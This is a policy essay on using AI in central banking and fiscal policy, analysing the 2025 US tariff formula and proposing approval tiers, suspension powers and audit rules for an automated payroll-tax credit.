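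Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI is least reliable when the decisions are most important. They fear that authorities will miss this because trust builds up in ordinary times. If a system has forecast well for ten quiet years, officials may trust it to manage a crisis even though its record doesn't include one.

### Can central banks keep people in the loop?

Institutions usually respond to such worries by promising that people will always stay in or on the loop for anything important. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that this promise "is not credible" because a bank that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose money to a rival that does not. Competition will therefore lead private firms to remove people from the loop, whatever they have promised.

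This argument is strong for private finance but doesn't apply directly to interest rates. No other central bank is competing to set the dollar interest rate first, so the Federal Reserve's committee can wait six weeks between meetings without losing business.

Their earlier paper argues that approval by the authorities themselves could also become a formality. An official who does not understand an AI system's reasoning can do little but accept its advice, especially if it presents one sensible option and one disastrous one. As the authority comes to depend on the system, switching it off becomes too dangerous to consider.

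Speed is the most serious difficulty. When a shock hits, each bank must decide whether to stay in the market or sell before everyone else does. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to shorten a crisis that once took days or weeks to minutes or hours. This is a forecast, but there are precedents. Automatic selling programs helped drive share prices down 23 per cent in one day in October 1987. Even without AI, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw 42 billion dollars in a day in March 2023.

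They therefore suggest that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically when market indicators reach set levels. Banks that know help is coming have less reason to panic but may take bigger risks, so the loans would require collateral agreed beforehand. The plan resembles a stabiliser for the financial system, since people would choose the thresholds calmly and nobody would need to approve each loan in a panic.

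Danielsson and Uthemann also propose a more ambitious version, in which a central bank's AI system would test possible responses during a crisis and carry out the best one, alone or with a person on the loop. This is in some tension with their own warning about AI in crises. A simple threshold is cruder but easier to defend, because its designers can explain beforehand what it will do.

Central banks describe their own use of AI in more modest terms. Michele Bullock, the governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, said in September 2025 that her bank was not using AI to set monetary policy or any other policy. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, surveyed cybersecurity experts at major central banks for a 2024 paper. Most of their banks had adopted generative AI tools for security work or planned to, and the experts expected people to keep overseeing the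 models. Danielsson and Uthemann, citing anecdotal evidence, say authorities use AI mainly for routine forecasts, simple text analysis and low-level data processing.

These are roughly the tasks that their criteria favour, so central banks' current practice gives little reason to call them reckless. But the statements don't address the main worry, because a governor can truthfully say that AI does not set interest rates even when the committee relies on an AI forecast that no member could replace.

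### The tariff formula of April 2025

In April 2025 the United States used a formula to make one of the largest changes to its trade policy in decades. On 2 April President Donald Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on nearly every country, at rates from 10 to 50 per cent. He presented the rates as half of what each country charged the United States through tariffs, currency manipulation and other trade barriers.

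*Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, a note from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), explains the method. It looks for the tariff that would eliminate the US trade deficit in goods with each country. In simplified notation, the formula is

t = (m − x) / (ε × φ × m)

where t is the tariff, m is the value of US imports from the country and x is the value of US exports to it. The elasticity ε measures how strongly imports fall when their prices rise, and φ is the share of a tariff that passes into those prices. A tariff of t raises import prices by φt and so reduces imports by εφtm. Setting that reduction equal to the deficit, m − x, gives the formula.

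USTR set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so the formula reduces to the deficit divided by imports. Cole's *Trump’s Reciprocal Tariff Calculations Are Nonsense, Will Punish Mutually Beneficial Trade* cites Census Bureau figures showing that the United States imported 136.6 billion dollars of goods from Vietnam in 2024 and exported 13.1 billion. The deficit was 123.5 billion dollars, or 90.4 per cent of imports. The White House listed 90 per cent as the tariff Vietnam charged, then halved the unrounded ratio and rounded up to get a US tariff of 46 per cent.

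This calculation includes no Vietnamese tariffs or regulations. The economist Kimberly Clausing, quoted in FactCheck.org's *Trump's Misleading Tariff Chart* (2025), imagines an island that trades freely, sells Americans 100 dollars' worth of mangoes and can afford only 20 dollars' worth of American goods. The formula would put a 40 per cent tariff on the island's goods although it has no trade barriers. The formula also leaves out services, of which the United States sells more than it buys.

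The most damaging criticism accepts the formula but disputes one number in it. *President Trump’s Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that φ should be 0.945, not 0.25. The administration based its figure on how much tariffs raise prices in shops, but ε measures the response to prices at the border. Alberto Cavallo, whose research USTR had cited for the 0.25, agreed that φ should be close to 1 and said this would make the tariffs about four times smaller, according to Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula was rigged to get inflated rates* (2025).

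The other parameter, ε, was also uncertain. In its note, USTR mentions recent evidence that ε is near 2 in the long run, but uses 4 from older studies and calls this conservative, since a higher ε gives a lower tariff. The next table shows Vietnam's announced tariff scaled for each combination of parameter values.

| | φ = 0.25 | φ = 0.945 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 4 | 46% | 12.2% |
| ε = 2 | 92% | 24.3% |

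The same formula and trade figures could produce a tariff of 12 per cent or 92 per cent, depending on which published research an official preferred. The choice of parameters therefore mattered more than the arithmetic. With AEI's correction alone, no country's rate would have exceeded 14 per cent, and most would have fallen to the 10 per cent minimum.

USTR defended the method by arguing that calculating the effects of tens of thousands of foreign taxes and regulations individually would be "complex, if not impossible", and that persistent deficits were a fair stand-in for all of them. Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols* (2025) reports that Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, insisted that officials had "literally calculated tariff and non tariff barriers". Four days after the announcement, an unnamed White House official also defended the method, pointing out that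 using 2 for ε would have doubled the tariffs. AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* treats this as further proof that the method was weak.

USTR was right that trade barriers are hard to measure. Ina Simonovska, an economist whose work USTR's note cites, told FactCheck.org that the formula is correct if the aim is to balance trade with one country and nothing else changes. But USTR assumed that effects on exchange rates and the wider economy are small enough to ignore, and it held US exports fixed, as though no country would retaliate. Within eight days of the announcement, Trump had raised the tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 and then to 125 per cent as the two countries retaliated against each other. The Lucas critique predicts this kind of failure, because the formula left out how other governments would respond.

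A human was in the loop by the usual definition. The tariffs needed the president's order, and he halved the rates the formula produced. He also quickly reversed much of the decision, suspending most of the higher rates for 90 days on 9 April, while Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, was testifying to Congress about them.

It is much less clear who was responsible for the formula. Senator Raphael Warnock asked Greer whether his office had helped to develop it. Greer called the process "deliberative" in his written reply (U.S. Senate, *Questions for the Record submitted to The Honorable Jamieson Greer*, 2025) and said USTR had published the description on behalf of the White House. He added that any later changes to the rates would come from the president and reflect his judgement. The White House had first credited the formula to its Council of Economic Advisers. Outsiders still cannot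 tell whether anyone warned Trump that the rates depended on confusing two kinds of price.

Some people suspected that a chatbot had written the formula. Computing's *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations* reports that most chatbots recommend a similar shortcut, but its text is more cautious than its headline and concedes that "we can't know". The similarity doesn't show whether a chatbot was used, because an economist in a hurry could have produced the same figures.

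Either way, anyone could check the formula, which gave it an advantage over many AI systems. AEI published its correction two days after the announcement, using only the note and the research it cited. If a neural network had produced the 46 per cent, critics could have said the number looked too high but would have struggled to show which assumption was responsible. The speed of the correction also suggests that the White House could have found the problem before the announcement by showing the note to Cavallo.

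The courts eventually overturned the tariffs because Trump lacked the statutory authority to impose them. He had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. On 20 February 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and the court noted that Congress grants tariff powers explicitly and with careful limits. The court did not have to decide whether the formula made economic sense, so a president with a clear statutory power could have used the same numbers.

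Almost eleven months passed between the announcement and the ruling, although Trump paused or changed many of the rates during that time. On the day of the ruling he ended some of the tariff measures and imposed a temporary import surcharge, according to the list of orders on USTR's website. He based the surcharge on section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which caps such charges at 15 per cent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

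## How oversight of automated economic policy could be structured

The April 2025 tariffs had a president's approval and a published formula, but no independent body had to check the formula before it was used. A government that automates part of its economic policy can build in such checks from the start. It has to decide who sets the goal, how much the system may change on its own, who approves larger changes, what happens if the approver doesn't respond, who can stop the system and who checks its work. Central banks and the EU's budget rules already divide power among people in roughly this way, and much of this structure would also work for an AI system.

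### Setting the objective

The Bank of England chooses Britain's interest rate but not the goal it pursues. Under section 11 of the *Bank of England Act 1998*, it must maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. The Treasury must specify what price stability and the government's economic policy mean at least once a year, in a letter known as the remit. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, kept the inflation target at 2 per cent, according to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026).

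A similar rule for an AI system would stop its designers from quietly choosing the goal. But politicians might choose a bad goal, or change a good one shortly before an election. A public letter makes such a change harder to hide but doesn't prevent it.

The remit also leaves out a number that an AI system would need. Harrison and Waldron (2026), in *The MPC's remit and trade-off management*, describe it as an "incomplete contract" between the government and the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC). When energy prices push inflation up and output down, the committee must decide how much output to give up for lower inflation. In their simplest model, it tries to minimise

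(π − π*)² + λy²

where π − π* is the distance of inflation from its target, y is the output gap and λ is the weight on output. Inflation depends on output and on the price shock, s:

π − π* = κy + s

Here κ is how much an extra point of output adds to inflation. The best output gap is −κs / (κ² + λ). The table uses invented values of 0.5 for κ and 3 points for the shock, s.

| Weight on output (λ) | Inflation above target | Output below its sustainable level |
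|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 6% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 points | 3% |
| 1 | 2.4 points | 1.2% |

The committee's members can vote on the interest rate without agreeing on λ, the weight given to output, but an AI system needs a value for it. A value fixed in law would soon be wrong. Harrison and Waldron argue for more weight on output while petrol prices are rising, and less if wages begin rising to keep up with prices. Instead of fixing λ in law, elected officials could publish a range and let an accountable committee choose a value within it and explain its choice.

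Leaving the weight unstated also has a disadvantage, because the remit then contains no figure to compare with the committee's choices. In *It's not the Bank of England's job to support the Chancellor*, Ormerod (2026) complains that the MPC protects the economy at the expense of its target, noting that inflation had been below 2 per cent in only one month of the previous five years. In the model's terms, he wants a much lower λ, but the remit cannot settle the dispute.

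### The delegated band and approval tiers

Legislators can set a band within which an automated system may adjust policy on its own. This spares officials from approving so many small changes that they stop reading them, and it limits the damage one wrong change can do. However, nobody approves individual changes inside the band, and legislators must choose its width before they know what kind of shock is coming.

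EU budget rules already let governments depart from a set path for public spending in some circumstances. The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, sets the path for each member state, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1263* (2024) provides two escape clauses. Article 25 covers a severe downturn in the euro area or the whole EU, and Article 26 covers exceptional circumstances outside one country's control. In both cases the European Commission analyses the situation and the Council decides whether to allow the departure, normally within four weeks. The departure must not endanger public finances over the medium term.

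*Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires* (Heimberger, 2026) reports that eighteen countries have used Article 26 to spend more on defence. Until 2028, they may exceed their spending paths by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year. The Commission has since extended the clause to energy security. This spending counts towards the 1.5 per cent limit and is also capped at 0.3 per cent of GDP in any year and 0.6 per cent in total, according to the Brussels Times' *Middle East conflict prompts EU to expand budget rule flexibility for energy*. No country can use the full energy allowance in all three years, because that would come to 0.9 per cent.

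Changes too large for the band should need approval from someone with more authority. The EU considered an extra tier of this kind. In June 2026, its economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said that countries that had used their whole 1.5 per cent could exceed it for energy after an additional check on their finances (Çakırtekin, 2026, *EU extends defense fiscal flexibility to energy investments*). The Commission's later guidance again described 1.5 per cent as the overall limit, so it is unclear how much this option still allows.

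Approval tiers direct officials' attention to the largest changes, but they also slow the changes most needed in a deep slump. Size is also an imperfect measure of the stakes. Excluding part-time workers from a tax credit could hurt them more than cutting its rate. A safer law would therefore let the system change only one number. A person would have to approve any change, however small, to who qualifies, the objective or the model.

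### When the decision-maker doesn't answer

A minister may not respond to a proposed change because she is ill, busy or reluctant to commit herself. If the law treats her silence as approval, a large change can take effect without her having read the proposal. If the law keeps the current setting until she responds, help may arrive late.

Keeping the current setting until a minister responds is usually safer for taxes and benefits, because a government can pay a missed credit later but would struggle to recover a mistaken one from millions of workers. Acting without waiting may be safer for emergency loans to a bank, because the bank could fail before the minister responds. This is a reason for the automatic lending that Danielsson and Uthemann propose.

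### Suspending the system

Section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* allows the UK Treasury to issue an order directing the Bank's monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require this. It must consult the Bank's governor first. The order expires after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. While the order is in force, the Bank's normal objectives do not apply.

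The short deadline makes it hard for a government to turn an emergency into permanent control, but there are two gaps. The 28 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or when either House adjourns for more than four days. An order made at the start of a six-week recess could therefore last ten weeks without a vote. Section 19 also does not ban a new order when the old one expires. A law on automated policy could close both gaps by counting calendar days and requiring a vote before any second order.

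The power to suspend an AI system should be narrower than the power in section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998, which allows the Treasury to substitute its own policy for the Bank's. Whoever suspends the system should be able to freeze the current policy setting but not choose a new one, so that they gain little political advantage from suspending it. The finance minister, the state auditor and the head of a fiscal council (an independent body that checks the government's budget forecasts) could each have this power. Restarting the system would require the agreement of a second office, and parliament would vote if the two offices could not agree within 28 days.

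Such a rule would help prevent a repeat of Robodebt, in which officials corrected individual debts but kept using the unlawful method. However, it could also let a false alarm freeze support during a slump.

The power to suspend an automated system is useful only if someone notices when it goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight: people who can halt individual outputs, people who track performance over time and redesign the system, and compliance officers who enforce legal duties. In a finance ministry, these could be a duty economist, the forecasting unit and an internal auditor.

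### Explaining, recording and renewing

If British inflation moves more than one percentage point from its target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the chancellor. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, the letter should explain what went wrong, what the Monetary Policy Committee is doing about it, how long inflation should take to return to target and how much volatility in output the committee has accepted. The governor must write again after three months if inflation is still outside the range. The chancellor replies, saying whether the committee has struck the right balance.

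This prevents officials from drifting from their goal without comment, but the exchange of letters can become a ritual. In one such letter, the Bank of England (2026) noted that official figures published on 22 April put March inflation at 3.3 per cent. The governor's letter and the chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), are both dated 30 April, which left no time for public questioning between them. The two exchanged letters again in September.

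For an automated policy, a named official should write the explanation, since nobody can dismiss an AI system for giving a false one.

The proposed FORM Act (US House of Representatives, *H.R. 3189*, 2015) would have required the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee to send Congress a policy rule within 48 hours of each meeting. In the version that a House committee sent to the full House, the filing had to include the numbers that produced the current interest rate and the names of the members who voted for the rule. The rate-setting committee also had to justify any substantial difference from a version of the Taylor rule.

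The Federal Reserve could have departed from its rule when market conditions changed, as long as it explained why and filed a new rule within 48 hours. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), would have checked compliance. If the GAO found a breach, a congressional committee could have summoned the Federal Reserve's chair and requested an audit of monetary policy itself.

The House passed the bill in November 2015, but it never became law. The Obama administration opposed it in a *Statement of Administration Policy* (2015), arguing that independence from political pressure was key to the Federal Reserve's credibility. In *Federal Reserve*, Labonte (2015) considers some trade-off between independence and accountability unavoidable. The audit on request was probably the most dangerous provision, because politicians who disliked a rate rise could have requested an audit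 as punishment and set its terms. An auditor of automated policy should work to a fixed timetable, check whether officials followed the procedure, and leave the choice of policy setting to the people responsible for it.

The published rule would need adapting for AI because readers can learn little from the internal numbers of a large neural network. Officials could instead publish a simple reference formula beside each AI proposal and explain any large difference between the two.

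Officials should record the data, the model version, the model's proposal, the human decision and the reasons for it, so that an auditor can rerun the calculation. Good records also stop people from inventing a better explanation after a failure. But officials may write more cautiously if they expect publication, and releasing some forecasts early could move markets, so those forecasts should stay confidential for a fixed period.

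An end date forces legislators to review the whole arrangement. Article 25 of the EU regulation limits each departure from the spending path to one year. But an end date can also create a shock. Heimberger expects pressure for budget cuts to return when the defence clause expires, with the greatest risk to social protection, which makes up about 40 per cent of government spending in the EU.

### Different people for different instruments

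An independent committee should set interest rates because its members have less to gain than politicians from a boom before an election. They also build up experience by voting on rates every few weeks. The government can still contribute to the discussion. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, for example, a Treasury observer can attend Monetary Policy Committee meetings and speak but not vote.

The head of government should decide on an emergency tax cut. Such a cut favours some groups over others and leaves future taxpayers with the bill, so a committee that voters cannot remove would have a weak claim to choose it. A head of government can commit several departments at once and must win a vote in the legislature. But she also has the strongest electoral motives, and she should not control the auditor or the fiscal council too, because it is dangerous for one person to hold all the controls.

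| Instrument | Who decides | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pension increases in line with inflation | Parliament, once, by setting the formula | The goal is agreed and the figure is public |
| Small changes to a temporary tax credit | AI system within a delegated band | They recur and officials can reverse them |
| Interest rates | Independent committee | Politicians gain from short-term stimulus |
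| Emergency tax and spending package | Head of government, with a legislative vote | It creates winners, losers and public debt |
| Emergency loans to banks | Central bank, on terms agreed beforehand | Delay can be fatal and taxpayers may bear losses |

Both a committee and a head of government have drawbacks as overseers. Voters can do little about a committee that misjudges inflation, and they may have to wait years to remove a head of government who wastes an emergency package.

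### A temporary payroll-tax credit

In a hypothetical scheme, an AI system adjusts a temporary credit that lowers workers' payroll tax rate by 0 to 2 percentage points. A worker who earns 3,000 euros a month keeps an extra 30 euros a month for each point.

A change of up to 0.25 points takes effect after public notice. A larger change of up to 0.5 points needs the finance minister's written decision within ten days. Anything larger needs the approval of the head of government and a vote in the legislature. If a required decision or approval is not given, the current setting stays in place. The scheme lapses after four quarters.

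Suppose parliament sets a target of one point of credit for each percentage point by which unemployment is likely to exceed 5 per cent, up to a maximum of 2 points. The AI system forecasts unemployment and makes one proposal a quarter. Total wages are 1,000 billion euros a year, so each point of credit, worth 1 per cent of wages, costs 2.5 billion euros a quarter.

In an ordinary downturn, the year might go like this.

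| Quarter | Unemployment forecast | Proposed credit | Change | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 0.2 points | +0.2 | None, after public notice |
| 2 | 5.6% | 0.6 points | +0.4 | Finance minister |
| 3 | 6.3% | 1.3 points | +0.7 | Head of government and legislature |
| 4 | 6.1% | 1.1 points | −0.2 | None, after public notice |

If every proposal took effect at the start of its quarter, the credit would cost 8 billion euros over the year. But the third proposal needs a vote. If the vote takes 26 days, as it did for the German VAT cut after its announcement, workers will miss about 500 million euros of support. If the minister had also failed to answer in the second quarter, they would have missed another 1 billion, and the third proposal would have been an increase of 1.1 points instead of 0.7.

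When the scheme ends, the credit falls at once from 1.1 points to zero, although unemployment is still above 6 per cent. A worker earning 3,000 euros a month loses 33 euros a month. Parliament approved this cut a year earlier, when nobody knew what the economy would look like. Parliament should therefore schedule a renewal vote before the last quarter ends, with the option of phasing the credit out.

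Now suppose the economy is stable but the statistics are wrong. The credit stands at 0.2 points, and the correct unemployment forecast is 5.2 per cent. A faulty release leads the system to forecast 6.2 per cent and propose a credit of 1.2 points. The one-point increase needs a vote, which gives statisticians time to find the mistake and economists time to check the release against benefit claims and tax records. If they catch the error, workers and taxpayers lose nothing.

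A smaller error is more likely to get through. If the forecast is too high by 0.2 points, the credit rises after public notice, and the mistake costs 500 million euros over a full quarter. A single change made without waiting for a person's approval can cost at most 625 million euros a quarter.

The rules also make some errors hard to undo. If parliament approves the faulty proposal before the statisticians withdraw the figure, correcting it requires a cut of one full point, which needs another vote. The wrong setting stays in place until parliament holds that vote. The law should let the finance minister restore the previous setting without a vote if the fiscal council certifies that the data were wrong.

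Approval tiers don't help if a faulty figure hides a slump, because the AI system would propose no change and nobody would have anything to approve. The minister should therefore have to respond publicly whenever the fiscal council's own forecast warrants a change of more than 0.5 points and the system has proposed none.

Central banks already use software to look for suspicious data. BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025) describes a method in which a model flags unusual figures and experts review them, then use what they find to improve the model. The experts are essential because a genuine crisis also produces unusual figures. US unemployment jumped from 4.4 per cent in March 2020 to 14.7 per cent in April, and a filter that automatically rejected extreme values would have discarded the April figure. Statisticians warned that interviewers had misclassified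 many absent workers, and that the true rate might have been almost 5 points higher.

### Independent challenge

A second AI model from another supplier could make its own forecast each quarter. If the two models' proposals for the payroll-tax credit differed by more than 0.25 points, the decision would move up one tier, so a change the system could normally make alone would go to the minister. This would catch some errors that neither supplier would admit to, but a government would have to pay for two systems and accept more delay. The law should also name one model as the source of the official proposal, so that ministers could not pick whichever forecast they preferred.

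A fiscal council can question the assumptions that both models share if it has its own economists and data. It also needs the right to comment without being asked. In September 2022 Britain's finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the country's fiscal council. Government bond prices fell so sharply that the Bank of England intervened.

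A 2024 law now requires the office to assess any package costing at least 1 per cent of GDP, even if the Treasury does not ask. The law exempts temporary emergency measures, which could include a credit like the one in the illustration. An automated scheme should give the council its role from the first day, because the scheme might otherwise fall under the same exemption.

Staff need practice at working without the system. Once a year, the ministry's economists could prepare a quarter's proposal by themselves, then compare it with the AI system's. They could also rehearse a suspension, in which one official discovers a data error and another has to freeze the credit. For financial crises, Danielsson and Uthemann suggest connecting the authorities' AI systems to those of private firms, so officials can ask how the firms' systems would respond to a shock or a new policy. Rehearsals are an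 easy target for budget cuts because they take up skilled people's time in quiet periods.

Green would go further and require an agency to prove that its staff can oversee a system before the agency uses it. A government could meet much of that requirement by running the payroll-tax scheme on past data for a year before any credit depended on it.

### Delay

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that requiring human approval in a financial crisis may be counterproductive as well as slow. Private firms' AI systems will take the central bank's likely response into account. If they expect the response to come too late, their best move may be to sell at once, which could turn a shock the market could have absorbed into a crisis.

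This is a strong argument for agreeing on emergency loans in advance, but it hardly applies to a payroll-tax credit. Employers usually pay wages once a month, so saving a few hours gains nothing. The 26-day wait for a vote matters more, and the law could reduce its effect by letting the first 0.25 points apply while parliament debates the rest. In the illustration, this would cut the missing support from about 500 million euros to 320 million. If parliament refused the larger change, the interim step would lapse too.

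Removing an approval does not always speed things up. Only Italy and Greece had asked to use the energy extension to the escape clause more than three and a half months after the Commission proposed it, according to Euractiv's *Crise énergétique*. Analysts and officials said other governments feared how bond markets would react, and a government with that worry would hesitate however quickly Brussels answered.

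### Overrides before an election

As an election approaches, a minister might approve every increase in the credit and block every cut. The rule on silence makes cuts easier to block. If the AI system proposes cutting the credit by 0.4 points, she can let the ten days pass without signing anything and keep the more generous setting for another quarter, which would cost 1 billion euros.

The best protection is to publish each proposal when it reaches the minister, and to record a lack of response as a refusal that she must explain. The fiscal council could then comment before the election. This would not stop a minister who thinks keeping the credit is worth the criticism, but voters would know that she had kept it.

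Published records can also show whether ministers tend to block cuts. Suppose ministers block four of ten proposals, and those four are the only cuts. If the direction of the change didn't affect their decisions, that split would happen by chance once in 210 times. A single four-quarter scheme gives much weaker evidence. Two approved increases and two blocked cuts would occur by chance once in six times, and an honest minister might have had good reasons for both refusals. Auditors would therefore need to compare decisions across several schemes and governments.

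Ministers could also influence the system before it makes a proposal, for example by choosing a supplier whose forecasts tend to be pessimistic, and an override record would not reveal this. The fiscal council should therefore publish the size and direction of past forecast errors, and any change of model should need the same approval as a large change to the credit.

### Many small changes

The illustrative scheme has a loophole. Four quarterly increases of 0.25 points would raise the credit by one point without anyone's approval. A finance minister could approve 0.5 points each quarter and reach the maximum of 2 points, at an annual cost of 20 billion euros, without a vote in the legislature. If the system could propose increases monthly, it could reach the maximum by itself in eight months.

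The solution is to measure changes from the last setting a person approved, not from the previous quarter's setting. The system could act alone only within 0.25 points of the last setting the minister or parliament approved. The minister could approve changes only within 0.5 points of the last setting parliament approved. The EU's total limit for energy spending similarly stops countries from treating each year's allowance as a fresh start.

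Under this rule, the second-quarter proposal in the downturn would have gone to parliament, because a credit of 0.6 points is more than 0.5 points above the starting level of zero. Parliament would have voted twice that year instead of once. Legislators who found that too slow could widen the limits, but they would have to do so openly.

### Dependence on one supplier

A brief outage would do little harm to the payroll-tax scheme, because the credit would stay at its existing level. A supplier could do more damage by changing the model without notice, or by raising its price after the ministry's own forecasters had left. A foreign government could also order the supplier to cut off access.

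Switching AI suppliers may be difficult, as Danielsson and Uthemann expect most public and private institutions to buy their AI from a handful of companies. A ministry would have more control if it ran an open-source model on its own computers, but Danielsson and Uthemann think such models are probably less capable. If the ministry, the central bank and the commercial banks all use the same product, they may misread a shock in the same way.

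*How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) recommends mapping which institutions depend on which providers and planning for outages that hit many of them at once. It also warns authorities against favouring a small set of approved suppliers, a likely result of strict security rules. Both suppliers of the payroll-tax forecasts should have to disclose the models and data they use, because a government could otherwise pay two companies for essentially the same forecast.

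The ministry should also keep a way to calculate the credit without a supplier. In the illustration, a civil servant could put the latest official unemployment rate into parliament's formula by hand. If that rate were 5.9 per cent when the AI system would have forecast 6.3, the credit would be 0.9 points instead of 1.3. No company could withhold this support, though it would lag behind the slump.
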